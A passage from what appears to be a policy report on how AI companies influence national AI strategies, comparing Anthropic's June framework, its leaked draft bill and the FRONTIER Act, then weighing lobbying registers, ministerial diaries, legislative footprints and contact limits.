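The names of the task force's members were public, whereas Australians needed information requests to learn about many of OpenAI's meetings. Cohere's interests also differ from OpenAI's. A policy of buying Canadian AI would help Cohere and could take customers from OpenAI, so industry influence in Canada might lead to a strategy that American developers dislike. But a seat on a task force or a meeting in Canberra shows only that a company had access to policymakers, not that it changed their decisions.

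### What surveys of influence can measure

Wei, Ezell and colleagues' 2024 interviews with 17 experts are the best-known attempt to describe industry influence on US AI policy. Fifteen experts named agenda setting as a form of this influence, 13 named advocacy, and 10 named academic capture, in which companies influence research and researchers. Nine named control over information, seven named the industry's social status, and seven named its influence on the media.

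These numbers measure how many experts mentioned a channel. If 15 experts mention agenda setting and each thinks it has a small effect, it will still rank above a channel that seven consider decisive. The experts may also have relied on the same news stories. Their answers are most useful as a list of channels to investigate.

In 2026 another team of researchers searched 100 news articles for ways in which industry captures AI regulation and coded 249 instances. This is evidence that journalists often report such behavior. But reporters choose stories partly because they involve conflict or a famous company, and they can't report private meetings they never hear about. An article about a failed lobbying campaign can also contain as many instances as an article about a successful one.

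To measure the companies' effect on policy, researchers would need to know what the government would have done without them. Neither study estimates that. In the case of the Australian guardrails, for example, a news article could accurately report heavy lobbying in the months when the government changed course, even if the government did so for another reason.

### OpenAI's plans for after the midterms

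OpenAI has been open about its next attempt to set the agenda. Two days before the US midterm elections of November 3, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the company had been stockpiling policy proposals, some new and others repackaged, since August. It planned to start releasing them in the weeks before the new Congress takes office in January. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said companies could chase the moment or "seek to inform the moment via the power of ideas".

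The proposals include mandatory safeguards for the most powerful models, which Lehane calls "speed limits". OpenAI also planned to propose state legislation that would give residents a say in how companies build data centers and how the community benefits. Other proposals concern jobs, training and international standards.

The timing is shrewd because new members of Congress need positions on AI and have had little time to form them. OpenAI also hopes to reach people thinking of running for president in 2028. Candidates who adopt the phrase "speed limits" will be using OpenAI's description of the problem, in which AI development should continue at a safe pace rather than stop. But the proposals would bind OpenAI too, and VandeHei and Allen expected Democrats to bring more scrutiny of the industry whatever the company did, so OpenAI may be either setting the agenda or trying to catch up with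 it.

This campaign should be easier to study than the earlier ones because researchers know roughly when it began. They can compare bills introduced before November 2026 with later ones and look for ideas that only OpenAI had proposed, though the repackaged proposals will be the hardest to trace.

### Verdicts, case by case

In the table, "shown" means documents establish the claim. "Plausible" means the evidence fits the claim but fits another explanation about as well. "Unsupported" means the evidence is missing or suggests the claim is false.

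| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google got the federal override they wanted from the US plan | Unsupported | The plan only threatened some states' funding |
| The industry together made the US plan lighter on regulation | Plausible | Trump had already chosen that direction |
| Developers shaped the US program for AI exports | Plausible | They stressed the subject more than others did, but so had Vance |
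| Anthropic saved the federal testing body | Plausible | Other organizations asked for one too |
| OpenAI had close access to Australian ministers in 2025 | Shown | Emails and briefing notes record it |
| OpenAI's blueprint influenced the themes of Australia's plan | Plausible | Officials noticed the overlap, but may have had the ideas first |
| OpenAI supplied text for Australia's plan | Unsupported | No released draft shows it, though the department withheld many pages |
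| Australia's plan relied on OpenAI's economic estimate | Unsupported | The plan gives no GDP estimate |
| OpenAI's blueprint led Australia to drop its guardrails | Unsupported | The pause came before the blueprint |
| Anthropic changed the text of its agreement with Australia | Shown | Officials accepted nearly all its edits |
| Cohere influenced Canada's strategy | Plausible | Its executive sat on the task force, which establishes only access |

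## What changed when Anthropic turned its roadmap into a draft bill?

Anthropic had turned its June 2026 framework into legal text by late September, giving readers a rare chance to see how a company fills in the details its roadmap left open. Between those dates, members of Congress wrote their own bill on the same subject, so readers can also see how others handled the same choices.

### What Anthropic proposed in June

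In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, the test results for each materially more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident.

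Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models and publish a review of the developer's conclusions. Anthropic worried that developers would shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that public money or a common industry fund pay for the work. It also wanted the government to publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them.

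Anthropic was less definite about the power to block a model. It listed "possible approaches" and said lawmakers could mix and match them. In one, an agency could act if the developer failed to publish its reports, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or let it act only on the listed violations.

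Anthropic was more forceful in its shorter summary, where it wanted the government's authority to block or deter dangerous deployments to go "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress".

### The draft that Politico published

The draft is 37 pages long and was last edited on September 29, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). It is unfinished. The section for Congress's findings is empty, the title has three alternatives in brackets, and penalties and some time limits are blank or in brackets. Anthropic wrote in June that fines should grow with a developer's global revenue, but the draft doesn't set their size.

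The draft bill keeps much of the June proposal. It has the same training threshold and a $500 million revenue test, and outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. The Commerce Department would be the regulator.

The draft bill narrowed the government's power to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

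One of Anthropic's June options would have let an agency stop a developer's next model because the developer had skipped its evaluation. As Politico describes the draft, Commerce would instead have to show that a disaster was imminent, which is hard to do for a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

### Framework, draft bill and FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill grew out of one part of a broader draft they had released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The table uses the July text.

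| Question | Anthropic's framework, June | Draft bill, September | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What standards must evaluators meet? | Government would publish standards and explore licensing | None; they register with Commerce and certify themselves | Commerce licenses those that assess the very largest developers |
| Who pays them? | Ideally government or a pooled fund | The developer may, if payment doesn't depend on the result | The developer may pay its annual auditor on the same condition; Commerce writes funding-disclosure rules for licensed evaluators |
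| Who can block a model? | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The secretary of commerce |
| How much harm must be at stake? | "Significant" death, injury or damage, in line with California law | More than $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same figures |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Not specified | Commerce, which must make its own detailed case | Commerce, which must show "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing |
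| Does the court defer to the regulator? | Not specified | No | Yes; it can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful |
| Which state rules would it displace? | None, unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and then only narrowly | Rules on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, plus state suspensions of models over catastrophic risk | Rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |
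| Can the regulator update the rules? | Yes, with an annual review of who is covered | Not the standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe | Yes, but it can only raise the thresholds for coverage |

The draft and the FRONTIER Act use the same harm figures, but the Act's list of causes is different. It also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

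Both bills also let developers choose their own evaluators, so Anthropic's June idea of random assignment is in neither.

### Who acts first

The number 45 appears in both bills, but it means different things.

If an evaluator decides that a model already on sale could soon help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, the FRONTIER Act gives the evaluator at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary can suspend the model on a preliminary determination, but normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The first suspension order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market longer, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days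 and can be renewed.

Under Anthropic's draft, the 45 days begin only once a judge has agreed with Commerce, and the model can stay in use until then. According to Bot Mutiny, the evaluator's 72 hours also start later, when the assessment is complete. An evaluator who saw a danger halfway through might have no legal duty to report it until the assessment was finished.

The difference in how much courts defer to Commerce could matter even more. When experts are divided, a judge might find Commerce's reading of the evidence reasonable but the developer's slightly more convincing. In that case, a final order would stand under the FRONTIER Act, because a reasonable decision isn't arbitrary, but Commerce would lose under the draft.

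There are good reasons for the draft's approach. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could lose weeks of sales because an official's first impression was wrong, and no court could review the official's order during that time except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could also threaten a company with such an order in a dispute about something else. Lawmakers have to decide whether the public or the developer should bear the risk of a mistake while the facts are unclear, and people who agree that the government needs "authority to block" can disagree about that.

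### What the critics said

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, objected to the lack of licensing. Without it, he argued, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026) quotes him and agrees in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

Bullock's argument is strong, since the developer chooses the evaluator and may pay it. But the argument also applies to part of the FRONTIER Act, because the auditors who check large developers' compliance each year need "demonstrated competence" but no license. Only evaluators of the very largest developers need a license. Commerce can revoke it if models they assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had spotted the problem and recommended a fix. The act protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe,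 so the risk of losing the license is their main incentive to be careful.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the court to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. A defender could reply that the court would already have that harm in mind, because it would reach this step only after finding a risk of mass casualties. But judges usually assume that lawmakers' omissions are deliberate, and the missing requirement could be added in one line.

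Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. If he is right, the draft did the opposite of what Anthropic had asked for in June, at least in the states.

The two bills are more alike at the federal level. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act also makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

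The Commerce Department had earlier imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access, according to LawAI. Whether the controls were wise depends on how serious the model's vulnerability was, which people dispute. But the case shows that the government could already take a model off the market without the hearings and deadlines in either bill.

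Hashim's broadest complaint was that the draft couldn't adapt. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states would lose much of their power to set their own, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, similarly said that a law that displaces many state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. By contrast, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

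Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that frontier risks call for taking a model down first and arguing about it later, because some mistakes can't be undone. He adds that the evaluator the company picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He also objects to circulating the draft. Members of Congress treat a company's bill as what the company is asking for, so a weak one can become the starting point for bargaining even if the company would welcome something stronger.

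Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspect that Anthropic put its business interests first. The text fits that explanation, but it also fits others, and nothing published so far shows which is right. A company that had just lost a product to an abrupt government decision might sincerely want courts to check the government's power, and lawyers working quickly might have copied familiar procedures without thinking hard about speed.

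### Where the draft was stronger

Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in how it dealt with companies' security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automated AI research.

The draft bill also covers smaller developers than the FRONTIER Act does. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the draft's. Its requirement for a licensed evaluator applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would meet the draft's revenue threshold but wouldn't need a licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act. A government could reasonably combine the draft's broader coverage with the FRONTIER Act's blocking power.

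The FRONTIER Act is stricter than Anthropic's June framework on incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone's life is in immediate danger.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic first responded by defending the draft bill. Bot Mutiny quotes a spokesperson who told Politico that "this bill represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and that Congress should act on them.

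Within days, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a fuller reply, which Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino said federal policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and his team had put the ideas into legislative language and shared it with a few congressional offices working on the subject. The draft left out things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some of the ideas were so new that the company hadn't worked out whether they could become policy language.

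Cimino then took up the criticisms:

- On preemption, he said Anthropic would update the wording to match the framework. It would make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He said the draft already protected state liability law and favored the states where it was ambiguous.
- On blocking, he defended the use of courts and compared it to the way judges deal with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. But he agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place.
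- On the harm threshold, he said the figures came straight from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz found the workplace comparison unconvincing because mistakes involving ordinary workplace dangers are usually survivable. He accepted that the government might abuse a blocking power but wanted a formal order that companies could quickly challenge.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the text, but that his team had gone beyond the task by assembling a complete document. He also said the preemption language was too broad. He took responsibility for both mistakes and said the company's position on regulation hadn't changed.

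*网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a fuller account of Amodei's remarks. He also said he hadn't read the draft, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill. For a real one, he wrote, he would read every word twice and spend weeks talking to members of Congress. He contrasted the draft with SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, for which he sketched several alternative structures himself, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and phoned the governor.

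The blanks in the text support the claim that the bill was unfinished. The spokesperson's statement that it represented Anthropic's proposals is harder to reconcile with Amodei's later view that it wasn't even a first draft. It is plausible that lawmakers asked for the bill, because they are short of drafting help, but both accounts of the request come from Anthropic. An office that received the document in the fall had little reason to suspect that the company's chief executive had never read it.

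### Where the bills stood in December

No revised version of Anthropic's draft appears to have become public by early December.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the House bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described an older, competing Senate proposal from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, under which developers would submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release.

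By December 4, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two more rival bills had appeared, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has therefore moved away on preemption from both the July text in the table and Anthropic's draft. None of the three is law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress.

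### What only the legal text settles

If a national AI strategy promised "legal authority to block dangerous models," either Anthropic's draft or the FRONTIER Act would fulfill that promise. An official who accepts the principle from a roadmap therefore still has to decide whether a minister or a judge acts first, whose reading of the evidence prevails, and what happens to the model in the meantime. Anthropic's framework listed court enforcement as one option among several and didn't address deference. The draft's use of the courts is consistent with that framework, but nobody could have predicted the blocking procedure from it.

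The draft did depart from the framework on preemption. It displaced state law but left out standards for evaluators, so it did not meet the condition Anthropic had set in June. A careful reader could have found this by comparing the two documents, but only after the draft was written.

The same gap exists in bills that no company wrote. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced that the FRONTIER Act would require "independent evaluation". Under the bill's definitions, evaluators would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many supporters of independent evaluation would be surprised that it could approve such a model.

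The definitions also affect which disasters count, because the FRONTIER Act's thresholds apply to each incident separately. If a model helped ten different attackers injure 40 people each, none of the attacks would reach the casualty threshold, although 400 people would be hurt in total.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that Commerce could raise the thresholds for coverage so that they catch the developers who present catastrophic risk. But the bill's text gives Commerce no power to lower them. The text also requires Commerce to consider more efficient training methods, which would normally be a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. Anthropic had warned in June that this might happen.

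Finally, someone has to decide when an updated model is different enough to need new tests. The FAA largely left the equivalent decision about aircraft to Boeing. In its framework, Anthropic asks for a new report when a model is "materially more capable" or has "materially weaker safeguards", but doesn't specify who judges what is material. The bill introduced in the House would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification", but developers would still apply those criteria to their own models.

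## Do rules on disclosure and contact limit industry influence?

The public learned about Anthropic's draft bill through a leak, and about many of OpenAI's meetings in Canberra through information requests. Governments could instead require disclosure of such contacts, or restrict them.

The current international standard is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024). The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, asks governments to publish who lobbied whom, on whose behalf, about which policy and with what aim, along with any supporting documents. The recommendation isn't binding, and most countries fall well short of it. According to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*, member countries on average meet 43 percent of its criteria for lobbying rules and 38 percent of those for putting them into practice.

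### Lobbying registers

A lobbying register is a public list in which lobbyists name themselves and report some of what they do. In 2025, 67 percent of OECD members had one, up from 55 percent in 2022. The OECD counted 29 working registers, including five outside its membership. All 29 require lobbyists to give their name or organization, but only 12 require them to name the law or regulation they want to influence, and only seven require them to report how much they spend. Even those 12 might not cover lobbying on a national AI strategy, which usually isn't a law or regulation.

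Lobbyists can also avoid registering. US law requires registration only from people who are paid to lobby, make more than one lobbying contact and spend more than 20 percent of their time lobbying. Someone who lobbies for nine hours of a 50-hour week does not have to register, and nobody checks how many hours people spend lobbying.

In *Political influencers*, Draca (2023) describes how he and two other economists tried to measure this. They followed politicians and congressional staff who left for lobbying firms between 1998 and 2012, and compared those who registered as lobbyists with those who didn't. Firms could expect 10 to 20 percent more revenue for each unregistered person they hired, about as much as for a full-time, mid-level registered lobbyist. Draca concludes that many of the unregistered hires were lobbying for more than a fifth of their time. That seems likely, although a well-known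 former congressman might also attract clients without lobbying much.

The number of unregistered hires grew fastest after 2008, while the number of registered lobbyists fell. Sunlight Foundation's *Erring on the side of shady* (2014) reports interviews with lobbyists, lawyers and recruiters in Washington, who most often cited a 2007 ethics law and an executive order from President Obama as the reasons. The law made congressional staff wait a year or two before taking lobbying jobs, and the order placed similar restrictions on people with lobbying experience who wanted to join the administration, so registering had become a career risk. This is good evidence that people avoid a label that carries penalties, but weaker evidence that they avoid disclosure itself.

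The case that registers improve policy is mostly theoretical. *The Case for Lobbying Transparency* (Zerbini, 2026) models a politician who chooses between two policies, one that an interest group wants and another that is more likely to be right. A competent politician knows which is right, but an incompetent one is unsure. The incompetent politician picks the likelier policy too often when nobody has lobbied him, because that makes him look competent, and picks the group's policy too often when the group has lobbied him.

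If a voter knows whether a group lobbied a politician, she votes him out for doing what the group wanted after being lobbied, but is more forgiving if he made the same decision without being lobbied. Doing what the group wants then loses the politician votes, so the group has to give him evidence at least as good as before.

In this model, publishing the group's advice adds nothing, because there are only two policies and the voter can see which one the politician chose. A national AI strategy has dozens of policies and definitions, so readers would also need the text of the advice. Also, few voters are likely to choose a government because of its AI strategy.

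Legislators may not expect much from disclosure. In *Incremental Lobby Reform*, Strickland studied lobbying laws in New York, Georgia and Michigan and found that legislators preferred disclosure to other reforms because it had little effect on their relationships with lobbyists.

### Ministerial diaries

Britain puts the duty to disclose on politicians, publishing a list of ministers' meetings every quarter. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's list for early 2025 (DSIT, 2025) shows that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and the data center company NScale between January 6 and 8. The stated purpose was to discuss the objectives of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Britain's AI strategy, which Kyle launched on January 13.

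All six diary entries have the same one-line description, and the list includes no papers or minutes, so the entries don't show whether the companies were negotiating the plan or being briefed on a finished document. A briefing seems more likely because the launch was less than a week away.

The list also comes out late. DSIT (2026), which covers October to December 2025, is dated March 24, 2026. A meeting in early October may therefore have stayed unpublished for more than five months, which is longer than the 2001 energy task force took to write its entire strategy.

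*Revealed*, by the British investigative news site Democracy for Sale, shows how much a diary can leave out. Its reporters used freedom of information law to get documents about a 25-minute meeting on July 24, 2024, between Kyle and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. A one-line diary entry wouldn't have revealed this agreement, though it doesn't prove that Hassabis changed any policy. The department said it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector".

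Diaries do help people identify which documents to request. In April 2025, someone used the published lists to request the briefings and notes for five of Kyle's meetings. DSIT released some of these documents in June, roughly nine to eleven months after the meetings (*FOI2025-00300*).

Many countries require even less. Vitale and Bitetti (2026), in *Regulating lobbying activities to protect competition*, surveyed the rules in 47 countries and found that two-thirds don't make policymakers disclose their agendas or the interest groups they meet. They also cite a study that was possible only because researchers had White House visitor records. It found that companies whose executives met key policymakers tended to have better stock returns, win more government contracts and get more regulatory relief. Successful companies may get more meetings, so this doesn't prove that the meetings caused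 these benefits.

### Legislative footprints

A legislative footprint is a published record of whom officials consulted on a law or strategy and what text those people supplied. The OECD also wants footprints to show what officials did to include a range of groups. The OECD recommends making footprints mandatory "to the extent possible" but accepts exemptions for confidential and market-sensitive information. Australia withheld dozens of pages about its AI plan on similar grounds, so a footprint with broad exemptions might have revealed little more.

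Unlike a register or diary, a footprint can connect a contact to a particular passage. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) describes an example from Slovenia, where 38 members of parliament proposed an amendment to delay standardized cigarette packaging from 2020 to 2023. The country's anti-corruption commission released documents showing that tobacco lobbyists had written key parts of the amendment and supplied justifications, which the members copied into the bill's explanatory notes. With a footprint, other members could have known about the lobbyists' role before they considered the amendment.

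There is little evidence on whether legislative footprints change decisions. The swaps bill lost Congressman Daniel Kildee's vote because of Citigroup's role in it, but the House passed it anyway. A weaker version of a footprint is already fairly common. In Vitale and Bitetti's survey, 19 of the 47 countries require officials to consult on new laws, consider the comments and answer them publicly. These rules cover formal comments but not drafts that lobbyists send privately.

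Disclosure rules rely on officials to record what they receive, and officials may fail to do so. A lobbyist can also suggest an idea by phone and let an official put it into words, or send a draft through a trade association. A long legal text is harder to hide, because somebody has to send the file.

### Who sits on advisory bodies

Canada put a Cohere executive on its AI task force, and Britain gave Hassabis a formal advisory role in January 2025. The OECD recommends that governments publish advisers' private interests and their past and present jobs, and apply conflict-of-interest rules to both advisers and outside consultancies.

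Researchers know more about conflicts of interest on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where outside experts vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with financial ties to the company seeking approval to members with no ties to any affected company.

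| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Seat on the sponsor's advisory board, and no other company's | 4.97 | 0.005 |

These are odds, so 4.97 doesn't mean five times as likely. The Upshot's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converts them into probabilities. Members overall voted for the sponsor 52 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those with ties only to the sponsor and 84 percent for those who sat only on its advisory board. Members with ties to several companies showed no detectable difference in voting from members with none.

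*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports that two earlier studies had found no significant link between financial ties and votes, but Pham-Kanter had far more data. Her results still don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because a company may invite experts onto its advisory board when they already think well of its drug.

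Removing committee members with conflicts of interest can also have unwanted effects. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval. Cooper and Golec also report that after Congress passed a law that in effect excluded conflicted members, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose.

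Pham-Kanter's finding about multiple ties may not apply to AI strategies. A drug vote concerns one company's product, so an adviser who also works for its competitors has reasons to vote either way. Many proposals in AI roadmaps, such as faster permits for transmission lines, would help every developer, so an adviser paid by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have three reasons to support them. Matt Clifford, the British government's AI adviser, had almost 500 private business interests, mostly in technology and AI, according to Democracy for Sale. He may have had little reason to favor one company, but policies that help the whole sector could benefit most of those businesses. To balance a committee on such policies, a government would need members who could lose from them, such as authors or electricity customers.

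Members can also have indirect ties through organizations that industry funds. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11 percent, the group's donors included the sponsor. The representatives often didn't disclose their groups at the meetings, and about 2 percent of the FDA's disclosure form covers such ties. The study didn't test whether these members voted differently. An AI task force could have the same problem if its civil society members came from think tanks that developers fund.

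The FDA's rules also have gaps. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) found that the FDA still hadn't finished conflict-of-interest guidance that a law had required more than 13 years earlier. FDA officials told GAO that the agency's "expert panels" are different from advisory committees and fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets openness rules for such committees. A government that wanted to avoid the rules could seek advice from a body they don't cover.

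### Limits on contact

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty has the strictest rules. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law. Under WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, officials should:

- meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible;
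- refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry;
- refuse any tobacco law or policy that the industry drafted or helped to draft;
- keep the industry's employees off any body that sets tobacco policy.

The guidelines encourage these measures but don't require them. They rest on the premise that the industry's interests and public health are in "irreconcilable conflict", a harsher view than most governments take of AI developers.

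Under the tobacco guidelines, officials should not accept industry drafts at all. This is much stricter than requiring a footprint, which still lets officials copy a company's text as long as readers can see where it came from.

The main evidence on compliance comes from Assunta's index of tobacco industry interference, which covers 100 countries. Scores range from 14 in Brunei to 98 in the Dominican Republic, and a higher score means more interference. Of the 90 countries with an earlier score, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same. Only nine countries have written Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws.

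Tobacco companies often bypassed health ministries and lobbied legislators, whom the rules cover less consistently. In October 2023, a Brazilian senator introduced a bill to legalize e-cigarettes and admitted that the tobacco industry had helped draft it. Five months earlier, the senator had taken a sponsored trip to a Philip Morris International plant in Italy. In Malaysia, the deputy health minister told parliament that the industry had successfully lobbied against a ban on tobacco sales to anyone born from 2007 onward.

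An advocacy network compiles the index, with support from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation. Local civil society groups score their own countries using only public information, so a secretive government can look better than an open one. The scores also mix interference with policy. New Zealand fell from 2nd place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* attributes the fall largely to the repeal of smoke-free laws, tax cuts that helped Philip Morris, and people moving between politics and lobbying. But a government might repeal a law without meeting any lobbyists. The index is useful for showing how companies get around contact limits, but it can't show how much the limits improve policy.

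Even Britain, which has joined the treaty, publishes little about its contacts with the tobacco industry. The University of Bath's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* found that government records listed meetings with tobacco companies but gave few details and no full minutes. The Scottish Parliament's lobbying register was more helpful because it included the topics discussed.

### What these rules would have revealed about AI strategies

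The table shows how good versions of the disclosure rules would apply to five contacts described earlier. The register would list the policy a company wants to influence, and the footprint would cover advice as well as text.

| Contact | Register | Ministerial diary | Footprint | Funding disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief economist meets Australia's industry minister | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
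| OpenAI and its consultants meet department staff in Canberra | Yes | No, since no minister attended | Yes | Only who paid the consultants |
| Hassabis agrees to be a "sense check" on British AI policy | The meeting only | The meeting only | Yes, if officials recorded it | No |
| Anthropic edits its memorandum with Australia | The contact only | No | Yes | No |
| Industry associations release a report that OpenAI funded | Perhaps | Only if a minister attends the launch | Only if they submit it | Yes |

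Footprints would have revealed the most about wording, but they wouldn't necessarily show who paid for a report. That matters because developers can reach officials through consultancies and think tanks. OpenAI told the Australian minister's office that it had funded the report in the last row of the table, and a rule requiring disclosure of funding would give everyone else the same information.

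The OECD recommends that lobbying organizations, including think tanks, disclose their larger sources of money, and that companies disclose what they give others for lobbying. But a company could still describe a grant as support for research, and a think tank's annual list of donors may not show which report each donor paid for. Governments would learn more if every organization had to name the funders of any report it submitted. This would also have helped when the consultancy Arthur D. Little assessed the EU's chemicals law while working for the German chemical industry.

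### Costs and limits of disclosure

One objection is that disclosure drives lobbying into private channels. The American evidence gives some support for this, and the OECD warns that registers requiring little more than a name may encourage more opaque methods. Published diaries miss letters, social media campaigns and money given to third parties, so a company can shift its lobbying to these. Governments can close some of these gaps by covering written contacts and junior officials, but not all of them. Most countries with a register have an authority that supervises it, but only 13 OECD members reported that theirs had investigated at least one possible breach in the latest full year.

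Disclosure also takes a larger share of staff time at small groups. If the basic paperwork takes 60 hours a year, it uses 3 percent of the policy staff's working time at a charity with one policy officer, and 0.06 percent at a company with 50. Research that Vitale and Bitetti cite suggests that the cost of starting to lobby already keeps smaller firms from doing it. The OECD suggests simpler forms that draw on existing databases, which would help. Contact limits like the tobacco treaty's avoid most of this problem because they apply only to the industry.

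A record of who said what doesn't show who was right. A company's claim can be accurate even if the company benefits from it, and a university's estimate can be wrong, so somebody still has to check the evidence. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger transparency rules, but also want governments and civil society to develop more technical expertise of their own.

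## How can a government get expertise that does not depend on developers?

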